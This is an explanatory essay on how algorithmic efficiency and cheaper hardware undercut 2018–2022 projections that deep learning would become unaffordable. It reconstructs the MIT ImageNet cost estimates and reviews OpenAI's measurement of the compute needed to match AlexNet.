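# Algorithmic efficiency and the projections that deep learning would become unaffordable

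## What a projection of computing cost holds fixed

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind modern image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. A deep-learning model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. A computer trains the model by tuning these parameters on examples until the function's outputs are good enough. The amount of arithmetic this takes has grown enormously. The Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, took about 700,000 operations to train. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) gives an estimate of 21 septillion (2.1 × 10²⁵) for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

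Between 2018 and 2022, several analysts concluded that growth of this kind would soon become unaffordable. Ryan Carey in 2018, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2022, asked how long anyone could keep paying for the largest training runs. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) estimated what better scores on standard tests would cost, and judged that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". Over the same years, other researchers kept finding ways to reach a given score with less arithmetic. Judging how far those savings undercut the projections first requires separating the different meanings of "the cost of deep learning", because these costs do not all rise and fall together.

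### Basic terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated it for image networks by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through that set. A common approximation, also used in the economic model *GATE* (2025), is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of data points. Under this approximation, doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples the compute. The projections were about the cost of training, which is incurred once, rather than the cost of inference (running the trained model to get answers), which recurs with every use.

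Loss is a model's average prediction error on text or images, so lower is better. For image classifiers, researchers more often report an error rate, the share of test images that the model labels wrongly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls both measures performance. It distinguishes performance from capabilities, such as solving coding problems, which are harder to quantify and can appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly.

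A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that gives loss or error as a function of compute, model size or data. If error falls in proportion to C^(−1/α), where C is compute, then halving the error takes 2^α times as much compute, or 32 times as much when α is 5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they remain regularities in past data and may break down beyond it. They also predict technical scores rather than usefulness. OpenAI, for example, discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

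Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. It doubles when the compute needed halves, and the time this takes is the halving time. Some writers use the phrase more loosely: the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes memory use and training time in its definition. The narrower sense comes from classical computer science, where one judges a sorting method by how many operations it needs to produce a sorted list. Machine learning has no equivalent of the finished list, only better and worse approximations, so Hernandez and Brown fixed a score and measured how much compute successive methods needed to reach it. (For the score of AlexNet, an influential image network of 2012, the requirement had fallen 44-fold by 2019.)

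### The cost identity

The accounting rests on one line:

cost of performance P at date t = (compute that P needs with the methods of date t) × (price per operation at date t)

Hardware progress lowers the price of each operation, and algorithmic progress lowers the number of operations needed to reach a given performance. Pilz and colleagues describe the same relationship from the buyer's side. The number of operations a dollar buys depends on the hardware, and the performance those operations yield depends on the algorithms.

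The gains from the two factors multiply. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, those rates would halve the dollar cost of that accuracy about every six and a half months. By their account, the actual cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving roughly every six months. The two results probably agree more closely than the uncertainty in the inputs justifies. The nine-month figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

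The price per operation depends on chips, on what cloud companies charge, and on how much of the time a program keeps the chips busy. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in a public competition cut the cost of training to a fixed ImageNet accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The compute needed for about the same accuracy fell only tenfold, over a somewhat different span of years. Most of the saving must then have come from a lower price per operation, and treating the whole factor of 184 as algorithmic progress would greatly overstate that progress. OpenAI, in its summary of the work, gave this as a reason for counting operations instead of dollars.

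Arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers costs less per operation, but it is not obvious whether to count the saving as a gain in price performance or in algorithmic efficiency. Pilz and colleagues treat hardware support for such arithmetic as a gain in price performance, while Hernandez and Brown leave it out of their efficiency figure. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) proposes counting the operations of a plain reference version of each model, with uniform precision and no shortcuts, because otherwise a change in how compute is defined can hide engineering gains. Moving a gain from one factor to the other leaves the total cost unchanged but changes the measured rate of algorithmic progress, so two studies can report different rates without either being wrong.

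The identity also covers only the final training run. Developers pay for trial runs and searches over possible designs as well. Hernandez and Brown point out that automated design search can make the final run cheaper while widening the gap between its cost and the project's total cost.

### Three costs that move differently

If P stays constant as the date advances, the identity gives the fixed-performance cost, which is how much it costs in each year to reach a score that somebody has already reached. Better methods and cheaper chips can only lower this cost.

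A projection can instead hold the date constant and raise P. It then gives the cost of the next improvement with today's methods at today's prices. Under a power law, this is a large multiple of what the last model cost, whatever the year. Thompson and colleagues estimated a cost of this type.

Frontier cost is what the largest or most capable model of a given date costs to train. Both P and the date change, and the identity cannot predict the outcome because developers decide how much to spend. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that frontier cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Carey and the Georgetown centre were concerned with frontier cost.

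Suppose that reaching some score takes 100 units of compute in year 0, and that better methods halve the requirement every 12 months. Each unit costs a dollar, and that price stays constant for now. Meanwhile, the leading developer triples its spending on its largest run each year.

| Year | Cost of the original score ($) | Spending on the largest run ($) | Effective compute of the largest run (year 0 = 1) |
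|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 50 | 300 | 6 |
| 2 | 25 | 900 | 36 |
| 3 | 12.50 | 2,700 | 216 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 8,100 | 1,296 |

After four years, achieving the original score costs one-sixteenth as much and the largest run costs 81 times as much, so headlines about sharply falling or sharply rising costs would both be accurate.

The last column is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. OpenAI likens it to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a unit of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown estimated its growth for actual training runs. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute of the largest runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency on the image task they studied grew 25-fold. Together, these gains mean that one would have had to scale up the methods of 2012 roughly 7.5 million-fold to match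 the big models of 2018. Hernandez and Brown describe the estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper, partly because it applies an efficiency gain from one image task to systems that played games or processed language.

If halving the error in this example takes 32 times the compute, that step costs $3,200 in year 0. This is far more than the $100 that anyone is spending, and a forecaster might reasonably call it out of reach. By year 4 the same step costs $200. The leader's $8,100 is enough for two halvings, which together cost $6,400, but a third would raise the total to $204,800. The forecaster in year 4 therefore faces the same 32-fold increase for the next halving as the forecaster in year 0, but from a lower error. If chips also halve in price every two years, the original score costs $1.56 by year 4 and the leader's money buys four times as many operations, but each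 further halving still takes 32 times the compute.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of such savings. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each budget reach a higher level. The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, and historically they have also raised their budgets faster than others. The exception is where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room to improve, so later savings mostly helped smaller developers catch up.

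### Omitted variables

An omitted variable is a factor that affects the outcome but is left out of the fit. According to the textbook *Introductory Econometrics*, the other estimates stay unbiased as long as the omitted variable is uncorrelated with the included ones. If it is correlated with them, their estimates also reflect its effect, and a larger sample does not remove this bias.

Suppose an outcome y depends on two variables, x and z, so that y = a + bx + cz, and z tends to change with x, so that z = d + fx. Fitting y to x alone gives a slope of b + cf instead of b. The error, cf, is zero only if z has no effect on y (c = 0) or does not change with x (f = 0).

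For deep learning, y is the improvement in test scores, x is compute and z is the quality of the methods, each on a logarithmic scale. Newer models have often had both more compute and better methods. In the invented example, spending and therefore compute rose 81-fold over four years while the error fell to about a quarter. An observer who plotted error against compute without allowing for the date would conclude that halving the error takes roughly eight times the compute, when it actually takes 32 times as much if methods stay the same.

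An observer who settles on eight overestimates the effect of compute, and will underestimate the cost of reaching a target if methods stop improving. If methods keep improving in step with compute, as they did in the sample, eight will work quite well. A different observer might compare models from a single year, correctly arrive at 32, and then estimate the cost of a target some years off as though that year's methods would still be in use. That estimate will be too high. Leaving algorithms out of the fit and leaving them out of the extrapolation are separate omissions, and in this example they bias the estimate in opposite directions. f can also be negative. If many of the newer models in a sample were small and economical, compute could look weaker than it is.

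Thompson and colleagues tried a version of their fit with a time trend for algorithms, so their statistics did not entirely omit algorithmic progress. However, they priced their targets on current hardware. They also raised the possibility that algorithmic gains might reduce the cost of performance behind the cutting edge more than they help advance the cutting edge itself, which bears on any reply to their projection.

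The invented example avoided that doubt by assuming that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every level of performance. Real measurements do not fully support this assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the rate measured by the fixed-score method can vary by around a factor of ten depending on the score chosen. Scaled-up early models reach an easy score without much help from new methods, so algorithms appear to contribute little. If the score is hard, an early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it, and algorithms then appear to account for nearly all the progress.

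More recent estimates have not settled the rate either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing figures for efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude across sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency for language models improves about 3 times a year, though the rate could be anywhere from 2 to 6. Because these gains compound, a projection that priced a target five years away using the methods available when it was made would overestimate the cost by a factor of 32 at the lowest rate and 7,776 at the highest.

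## The MIT projection of what ImageNet accuracy would cost

Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and three co-authors published *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in July 2020 and revised it in July 2022. Its best-known estimate is the cost of improving accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The best model of 2020 got 11.5% of the test images wrong. Thompson and colleagues first estimated that cutting this error rate to 5% would cost about $100 billion, then lowered the estimate to about $1 billion in the revision.

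Thompson and colleagues offered the estimates as a measure of how much more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to become before anyone could reach the target economically. They did not expect anyone to pay either sum. Whether efficiency gains since 2020 refute the projection therefore depends on the size of the gains compared with the improvement needed, and on whether the methods foreseeable in 2020 could have delivered that improvement, which they doubted.

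### A lower bound from theory

Thompson and colleagues argue that deep learning is compute-intensive by design. Successful networks tend to have more parameters than training examples. Noisy Student, the ImageNet record holder in 2020, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. If the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of examples, n, and training compute is proportional to the product of the two, then compute grows at least as fast as n². In statistical theory, prediction error generally falls no faster than 1/√n, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples and, with parameters growing in proportion, at least 16 times the compute. If performance is defined as 1/error, compute therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of performance.

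The extra parameters make a model more flexible. In a simulation for the 2020 version, only 10 of 1,000 candidate variables affected the outcome. A model restricted to the right ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model that included all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularisation, which penalises complexity, cut the 1,500 to 175 but reduced the computation much less. Someone who knows in advance which variables matter can avoid most of the extra data and computation, but nobody knows this for recognising photographs.

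Thompson and colleagues call the fourth-power rule a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it depends on the premise that parameters must keep pace with data, but it is still useful for comparison. Under this rule, cutting error from 9% (the record in 2022) to 5% would take (9/5)⁴, or about 10.5, times as much compute. Their projection is far steeper because of how they fitted it to published results.

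### From published papers to a power law

They collected 1,058 papers for the 2020 version and 1,527 for the revision, and extracted scores and computing details by hand. Most papers reported too little to be useful. The larger collection yielded 785 models, of which 114 had enough information about the hardware and 91 had enough to count operations.

Hardware burden and network operations are two different measures of compute. Hardware burden is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the running time. It is the cruder measure because it includes capacity that the program left idle. Network operations are the arithmetic operations that the network performs. In 2020 this meant the operations in a single pass through the network, and in 2022 it meant the operations over the whole of training.

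For either measure, the fitted equation has the form

log(1/error) = α + β × log(compute)

and compute then grows as performance to the power 1/β. In 2020, a fit to 51 ImageNet models gave an exponent of 9, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9, and explained 43% of the variation in error. The 2022 fit, to 80 models, gave an exponent of about 12, with an interval from 10.6 to 14.1, and explained 71%. At 12.5, the rounded exponent that Thompson and colleagues use in their text, halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much compute, against 16 times at the theoretical bound. They read the distance between the two as a sign that substantial improvements might be possible.

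Other researchers measure scaling by training one family of models at several sizes. The revision, unlike the 2020 version, includes a long comparison with such experiments. Some families scale much better than the field as a whole. For NASNet, a design found by automated search, compute grew only as performance to the power 5.3. Thompson and colleagues argue that such results can mislead, because a steep improvement from small to large may only mean that the small versions are bad. They calculate that if NASNet's trend continued, a version with the compute of one of the largest vision models would reach 6.85% error, more than two percentage points better than the record. Because nobody had produced such a model, they infer that the trend does not continue. The inference is suggestive, but it assumes that somebody would have tried to build one.

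They compare models from different researchers and years, which they present as a strength because it captures innovation across the field. Since the slope already includes some of that innovation, the projection does not give the cost of progress with fixed methods.

### Rebuilding the price of 5% error

Thompson and colleagues do not print the steps between their regressions and their cost table, but the coefficients are enough to retrace them. The reconstruction below is not in the paper. The 2022 costs follow from the fit to hardware burden, in which C is compute in FLOP:

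log₁₀(1/error) = −1.111 + 0.093 × log₁₀(C)

For an error of 9%, the left side is 1.046 and C is 10^23.2. For 5%, the left side is 1.301 and C is 10^25.9. The ratio of the two values of C is 10^(log₁₀(9/5)/0.093), or about 560. Thompson and colleagues give 567, which a slope of 0.0927 would reproduce exactly, so the difference is due to rounding. Their prices, based on renting Nvidia's V100 chips, imply roughly 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, so the 5% model would cost a little under $1 billion.

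With the 2020 hardware-burden exponent of about 14, the same method gives (11.5/5)¹⁴, or about 116,000, which is close to the published factor of 10⁵.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models in the hardware-burden fit | 13 | 104 |
| Record error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Exponent | about 14 | 10.8 |
| Extra compute for 5% error | about 100,000× | 567× |
| Cost of 5% error, power law | $10¹¹ | $10⁹ |
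| Cost of 5% error, exponential form | $10¹⁹ | $10¹⁴ |
| Cost of 1% error, power law | $10²⁰ | $10¹⁶ |

The compute multiple fell by a factor of about 200 in two years, mainly because the starting error was lower. That accounts for a factor of about 31, and the lower exponent accounts for the remaining 6.6. By the 2020 power law, the reduction in starting error should have raised the cost of the record model about 31-fold. However, in both tables the record model of the time required around 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. These are rounded values from fitted lines rather than actual figures for particular models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 2020 line was too steep.

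It also rested on very little data. The $100 billion estimate came from 13 models, and the slope of 0.07 had a standard error of 0.02. Moving the slope by two standard errors in either direction puts the extra compute anywhere from about 2,000 times to about a trillion times. The 2022 estimate is much firmer, with a 95% interval for the exponent that translates into roughly 270 to 1,400 times. (Only 36 ImageNet models in the revised data came with hardware details, so the 104 in the fit probably include models for which only operation counts were available.)

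These intervals assume a power law. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential form, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to 1/error. They report that it fits about equally well, yet it raises the 2022 cost of 5% error from $1 billion to $100 trillion. In one of their robustness checks, the error itself falls by 3.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in network operations, so reaching 5% would take only about 16 times as many operations. A line like that reaches zero error at a finite amount of compute, so it cannot hold indefinitely, but it would only have to hold from 9% to 5%. The existing data don't show which curve applies beyond the record, and the choice of curve changes the projection far more than sampling error does.

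### Adding the year to the regression

None of the fits behind the cost table has a term for time. The time trend for algorithms appears only in a separate regression on network operations, with the year standing in for better methods:

log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.065 × log₁₀(C) − 0.022 × year

At constant compute, the logarithm of the error falls by 0.022 each year. For the same error, log₁₀(C) falls by 0.022/0.065, or 0.34, each year, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.2. Over three years it falls by a factor of 10, the figure that Thompson and colleagues report in both versions. At this rate, the compute needed halves about every eleven months, close to the nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for ImageNet.

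Adding the year to the regression lowers the coefficient on compute from 0.082 to 0.065. Going from 9% to 5% error then takes about 8,500 times as many operations, rather than about 1,300 times. The coefficient falls because models with more compute also tended to be newer, which is the omitted-variable effect from the previous section.

The coefficients also show how much progress in methods is built into the simpler regression. The compute coefficient changed by 0.017, and 0.017/0.022 is 0.77, so in this sample a tenfold increase in compute came with methods that were on average 0.77 years newer. A 1,300-fold increase is 3.1 tenfold steps, which corresponds to 2.4 years of better methods. At an efficiency gain of 2.2 times a year, those 2.4 years reduce the compute needed by a factor of 6.5, which is the ratio of 8,500 to 1,300. The lower figure is therefore what the target would need in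 late 2024 if methods kept improving at the estimated rate, with more compute needed before then and less afterwards.

The table below shows how the requirement changes over time. The cost column is also based on the assumption that the price of an operation halves every two years, the rate that Pilz and colleagues reported for AI chips. Both columns are multiples of the 2022 figures for the 9% model.

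| Years after 2022 | Compute for 5% error | Cost for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 890 |
| 4 | 370 | 94 |
| 6 | 79 | 10 |
| 8 | 17 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

Better methods alone would offset the whole gap after 11.6 years. Dividing 1,300 by the annual gain gives only nine years because it counts 2.4 years of progress twice. With cheaper chips as well, the 5% model would cost as much in 2030 as the 9% model did in 2022. A developer willing to spend a hundred times as much could have it after about four years, for about $100 million.

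These dates are rough. The confidence interval for the exponent puts the multiple at frozen methods between about 2,500 and 53,000, and the calculation assumes that methods keep improving at a constant rate. Even so, it changes how to read the published costs. Thompson and colleagues treat the factor of 567 as a gap that more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to close. If the hardware-burden fit resembles the one for network operations, the 567 already includes some algorithmic progress and so understates the gap at frozen methods. It also overstates what someone who waited long enough would have to pay.

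### Whether the gains reach the frontier

Thompson and colleagues based their doubt about gains at the cutting edge on Hernandez and Brown's work on AlexNet's score. In 2020, they also suggested that finding better algorithms might itself require more compute.

Neither version tests the idea that gains are smaller at the cutting edge. The regression that includes the year assumes the same proportional annual saving for every model, whatever its error. A test would have to let the annual gain vary with performance. Thompson and colleagues separately analyzed the most efficient tenth of models and found an exponent of 11.9, nearly the same as for the whole sample, so compute matters about as much among efficient models. But that regression leaves out the year, so it cannot show how quickly the frontier of efficiency moved.

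By 2022 they had a different argument. They found a power law between compute and performance even after allowing for better algorithms, and concluded that the efficiency gain "does not alleviate the inflation in computational burden that we observe". This fairly describes the compute used at the frontier, but not the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In their own equation, the compute needed for 5% error falls by more than half every year.

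Thompson and colleagues proposed greater efficiency as the remedy. Both versions survey the options, including specialised chips, compressing trained networks, automated searches for designs that need less computation, and methods that build in expert knowledge. They found the gains so far too small. One compression method had halved the computation and another had cut it eightfold for a particular language model, but much of this work reduced the computation needed to run trained models rather than to train them. In 2022, they did not believe that even a combination of these approaches would yet be enough to dramatically reduce the steep scaling.

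Thompson and colleagues repeated in an MIT research brief that they did not expect anyone to meet the projected requirements, but the dollar figures still attracted attention. Gradient Flow's *One Simple Chart* highlighted the $100 billion projection for ImageNet and urged researchers to look for alternatives to neural networks. Synced (2020) led with the estimate of more than $100 quintillion for 1% error, but also reported Thompson's view that such costs would leave researchers little choice but to turn to more efficient methods.

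### What happened to the targets

The cost tables also cover other tests. MS COCO tests whether a model can find the objects in a photograph and draw boxes around them. SQuAD 1.1 consists of questions about Wikipedia articles. CoNLL 2003 tests whether a model can pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The costs below come from the power-law fits.

| Test | Target error | Cost in 2020 version | Cost in 2022 version | Low error reached (year) |
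|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5% | $10¹¹ | $10⁹ | 9.0% (2022) |
| MS COCO | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10⁶ | about 34% (2025) |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2% | $10⁷ | $10¹² | 9.4% (2022) |
| CoNLL 2003 | 2% | $10³⁵ | $10²² | 5.4% (2022) |

CoCa, a model trained on images and text, achieved the 9.0% error on ImageNet. It is now doubtful that 5% is a sensible target, because many of the labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the images used to test models and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images needed more than one label. A model that was always correct would therefore have an error of roughly 12% on the original labels, worse than CoCa's. To reach 5%, a model would have to reproduce more than half of the labeling mistakes.

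Models apparently do learn some of the annotators' mistakes. With the new labels, Volkov and colleagues found that accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for models trained on labelled images, and by 5% to 6% for chatbot-style models that accept images. A larger rise would be expected in the first group if those models had been right where the old labels were wrong. A power law fitted to the old labels doesn't account for this, because it assumes that error can keep falling towards zero. Past some point, extra compute would mostly make models better at reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

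The MS COCO projection changed far more between versions than the ImageNet one. The projected cost of reaching 30% error fell by a factor of a billion, from $10¹⁵ to $10⁶. In 2020, the fit to 33 models had an exponent of about 50. By that law, lowering the record error from 46.7% to the 38.7% in the 2022 table should have taken about 12,000 times as much compute, yet the compute listed for the record in the tables fell. (The record was actually lower than the 2022 table shows, since the same paper lists a model with a score of 63.3, which is an error of 36.7%.) A new fit to 20 models lowered the exponent to 16.

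The revised figure may have been much too low. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a new state of the art of about 66 on COCO's validation images, using an image model with seven billion parameters, and *DoorDet* (2025) gives 66.0 for an earlier system, Co-DETR, on a different set of COCO test images. The error is therefore still about 34%, three years after Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching 30% would cost around a million dollars. Researchers may also have lost interest in the target, since *DINOv3* describes performance on tests like COCO as "mostly saturated".

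For SQuAD, the projected cost went up, mainly because the measure of error changed. The 2020 version gave credit for partly correct answers, and the best model fell 4.6% short of a perfect score. The revision counts only answers that exactly match one of the reference answers, and the shortfall became 9.4%. People score about 82% on this measure, so a model that reached 98%, at a projected cost of a trillion dollars, would have to match the reference answers far more often than people do.

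The revised cost table omits machine translation because the models in the revised sample varied too little in compute for a reliable slope. In the 2020 version, the estimated cost of reaching a 10% error in translation was $10³⁵. According to that version's supplement, even a human translator may not get a perfect score on the scale used.

Researchers have since built harder tests, but many of these have problems too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited several sets derived from ImageNet and reports that 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images that its checks had flagged as mislabelled. Volkov and colleagues note that ImageNet accuracy is still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition.

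An accuracy that has already been reached is a better test of the efficiency gains. In the 2020 table, 88.5% accuracy, the record at the time, costs about $1 million. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed by a factor of 2.2 a year and the price of an operation kept halving every two years, the same accuracy would cost on the order of $1,000 in 2026. This estimate is extrapolated from those two trends rather than measured.

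## Compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet

Researchers have to extrapolate a fitted line to estimate the compute needed for a score that nobody has reached, but for a score that many networks have passed, they can retrain those networks and count the operations. In May 2020, two months before the first version of the MIT paper, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI published such a count for the performance of AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of interest in deep learning. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have given an 11-fold reduction over the same period.

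### Counting operations up to a fixed score

The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of images. The MIT projection was based on top-1 accuracy, a stricter measure on which AlexNet scores about 63%.

Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of well-known networks, mostly the examples supplied with the PyTorch library, using the suggested settings. They recorded how many epochs (passes through the training set) each network took to match AlexNet's accuracy.

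AlexNet performs 0.77 billion operations per image and was trained for 90 epochs of 1.28 million images each, which gives 8.9 × 10¹⁶ operations. The published total is three times as large, 2.7 × 10¹⁷. The difference matches the usual allowance for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as running the network forwards. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, performs 0.39 billion operations per image and needed only four epochs to match AlexNet, for a total of 6.0 × 10¹⁵ operations including the backward pass.

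The table shows the networks that set new records for efficiency, with dates from OpenAI's summary. Multiplying the two partial gains gives the total, apart from rounding.

| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer operations per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
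| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet performs 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it needed less total compute to match AlexNet's accuracy. The ShuffleNets learned more slowly than GoogLeNet and saved compute mainly by performing fewer operations per image. Hernandez and Brown got the EfficientNet figures from its creators instead of training it again, so the largest gain they measured themselves is 25-fold.

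VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50, one of the most influential designs of the decade, reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 2.2. The record for the least compute needed to match AlexNet did not improve between September 2014 and April 2017, then improved four times in just over two years, for a further tenfold reduction.

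### The causes of the gain

Hernandez and Brown credit five improvements for the reduction in compute. They removed individual features from a few networks to see what difference it made, but otherwise relied on less direct evidence, including the explanations of the networks' inventors, who have an incentive to stress what is new.

The first improvement is sparser convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter across an image, and in a dense convolution each output combines all the input channels. ShuffleNet leaves out many of these connections. Sparsity was also the main inspiration for GoogLeNet, so Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least the 4.3-fold reduction in compute that GoogLeNet achieved.

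Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network so that each layer receives inputs in a similar range, which allows larger training steps. Its inventors reported that it cut the operations needed to match the accuracy of Inception, another image network, by a factor of 14. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, the network did not learn, though they suspect that choosing the starting values more carefully would have helped. Residual connections, which both ShuffleNet and EfficientNet have, add the input of a block of layers to its output, so that the block only has to learn a correction.

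Network size also affects efficiency, because a network designed for high accuracy is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet. Shrinking ResNet-50 in depth, width and image resolution made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet was designed using architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs, and was 1.8 times as efficient as the best ShuffleNet.

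These factors cannot be multiplied together. If sparsity accounts for a factor of 4.3 in ShuffleNet v2's factor of 25, only a factor of 5.8 remains for batch normalisation and residual connections together, well below the 14 reported for batch normalisation alone at a different target. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in small language models, where multiplying the separate gains from several changes predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving.

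### How firm the 44-fold figure is

AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its creators had stopped training there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold efficiency gain instead of a 44-fold one. The halving time would have changed less, from 16 months to about 18.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had a larger effect. Under the original schedule it dropped tenfold every 30 epochs, and many networks first matched AlexNet at epoch 31, just after the first drop. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. If ShuffleNet v2 was one of the networks that first matched AlexNet at epoch 31, its gain under the old schedule would have been about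 16-fold rather than 25-fold. Some of the measured gain therefore came from a better training schedule rather than from the newer networks themselves.

Other biases understate the efficiency gain. Designers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching 79.1% quickly, and the AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained probably started from better initial values than the original.

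To check their choice of target, they repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's level, 92.9% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b1 reached it with a tenth of the compute ResNet-50 had used, which means the compute needed halved every 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months they found for AlexNet's level, since they had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the target.

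The tenfold figure is less certain than the 44-fold one. OpenAI's summary lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23. (A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a whole day.) Over EfficientNet-b1's 71 epochs, 0.75 teraflop/s-days is about 0.7 billion operations per image. This probably excludes the backward pass, because otherwise EfficientNet-b1 would need fewer operations to run than the smaller EfficientNet-b0. Including the backward pass gives a ratio of about 7.6 and a halving time closer to 19 months, which is still near the result for AlexNet.

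EfficientNet's total excludes the search that found its design. The count also starts with AlexNet, so it doesn't include how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown did not try to estimate this, but they believe first-time breakthroughs like AlexNet make up a larger share of progress than the savings they measured. They suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more.

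Measuring the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy cannot settle Thompson and colleagues' doubt about gains at the cutting edge, because AlexNet had already reached that accuracy in 2012. The doubt also applies to the estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, which uses ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold efficiency gain because EfficientNet came later. In that estimate, scaling up the methods of 2012 means adding compute, parameters, data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was more likely too low than too high, partly because the compute needed to translate at a fixed quality had fallen 61-fold in three years.

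The estimate also assumes that a saving measured on small runs is the same on very large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of some changes to language models grows with compute, so the true multiplier for the largest runs could be quite different from 25.

### Precedents outside deep learning

The computation needed for a fixed task may have fallen steadily outside neural networks too. Hernandez and Brown cite Katja Grace's 2013 survey of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, in which gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace considered these estimates optimistic because fields that progress quickly are easier to notice and measure.

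Their most dramatic precedent comes from mixed-integer programming, which finds the best solution to a planning problem when some quantities must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby timed successive versions of commercial software on 1,892 such problems, using the same hardware throughout. Over about two decades the software became roughly 500,000 times faster, doubling in speed every 13 months, while Moore's law gave a factor of about 1,500. Bixby ran a company that sold this kind of software, so he had a reason to show large gains. But the tests stopped any search after 30,000 seconds, which made the older versions look faster than they were.

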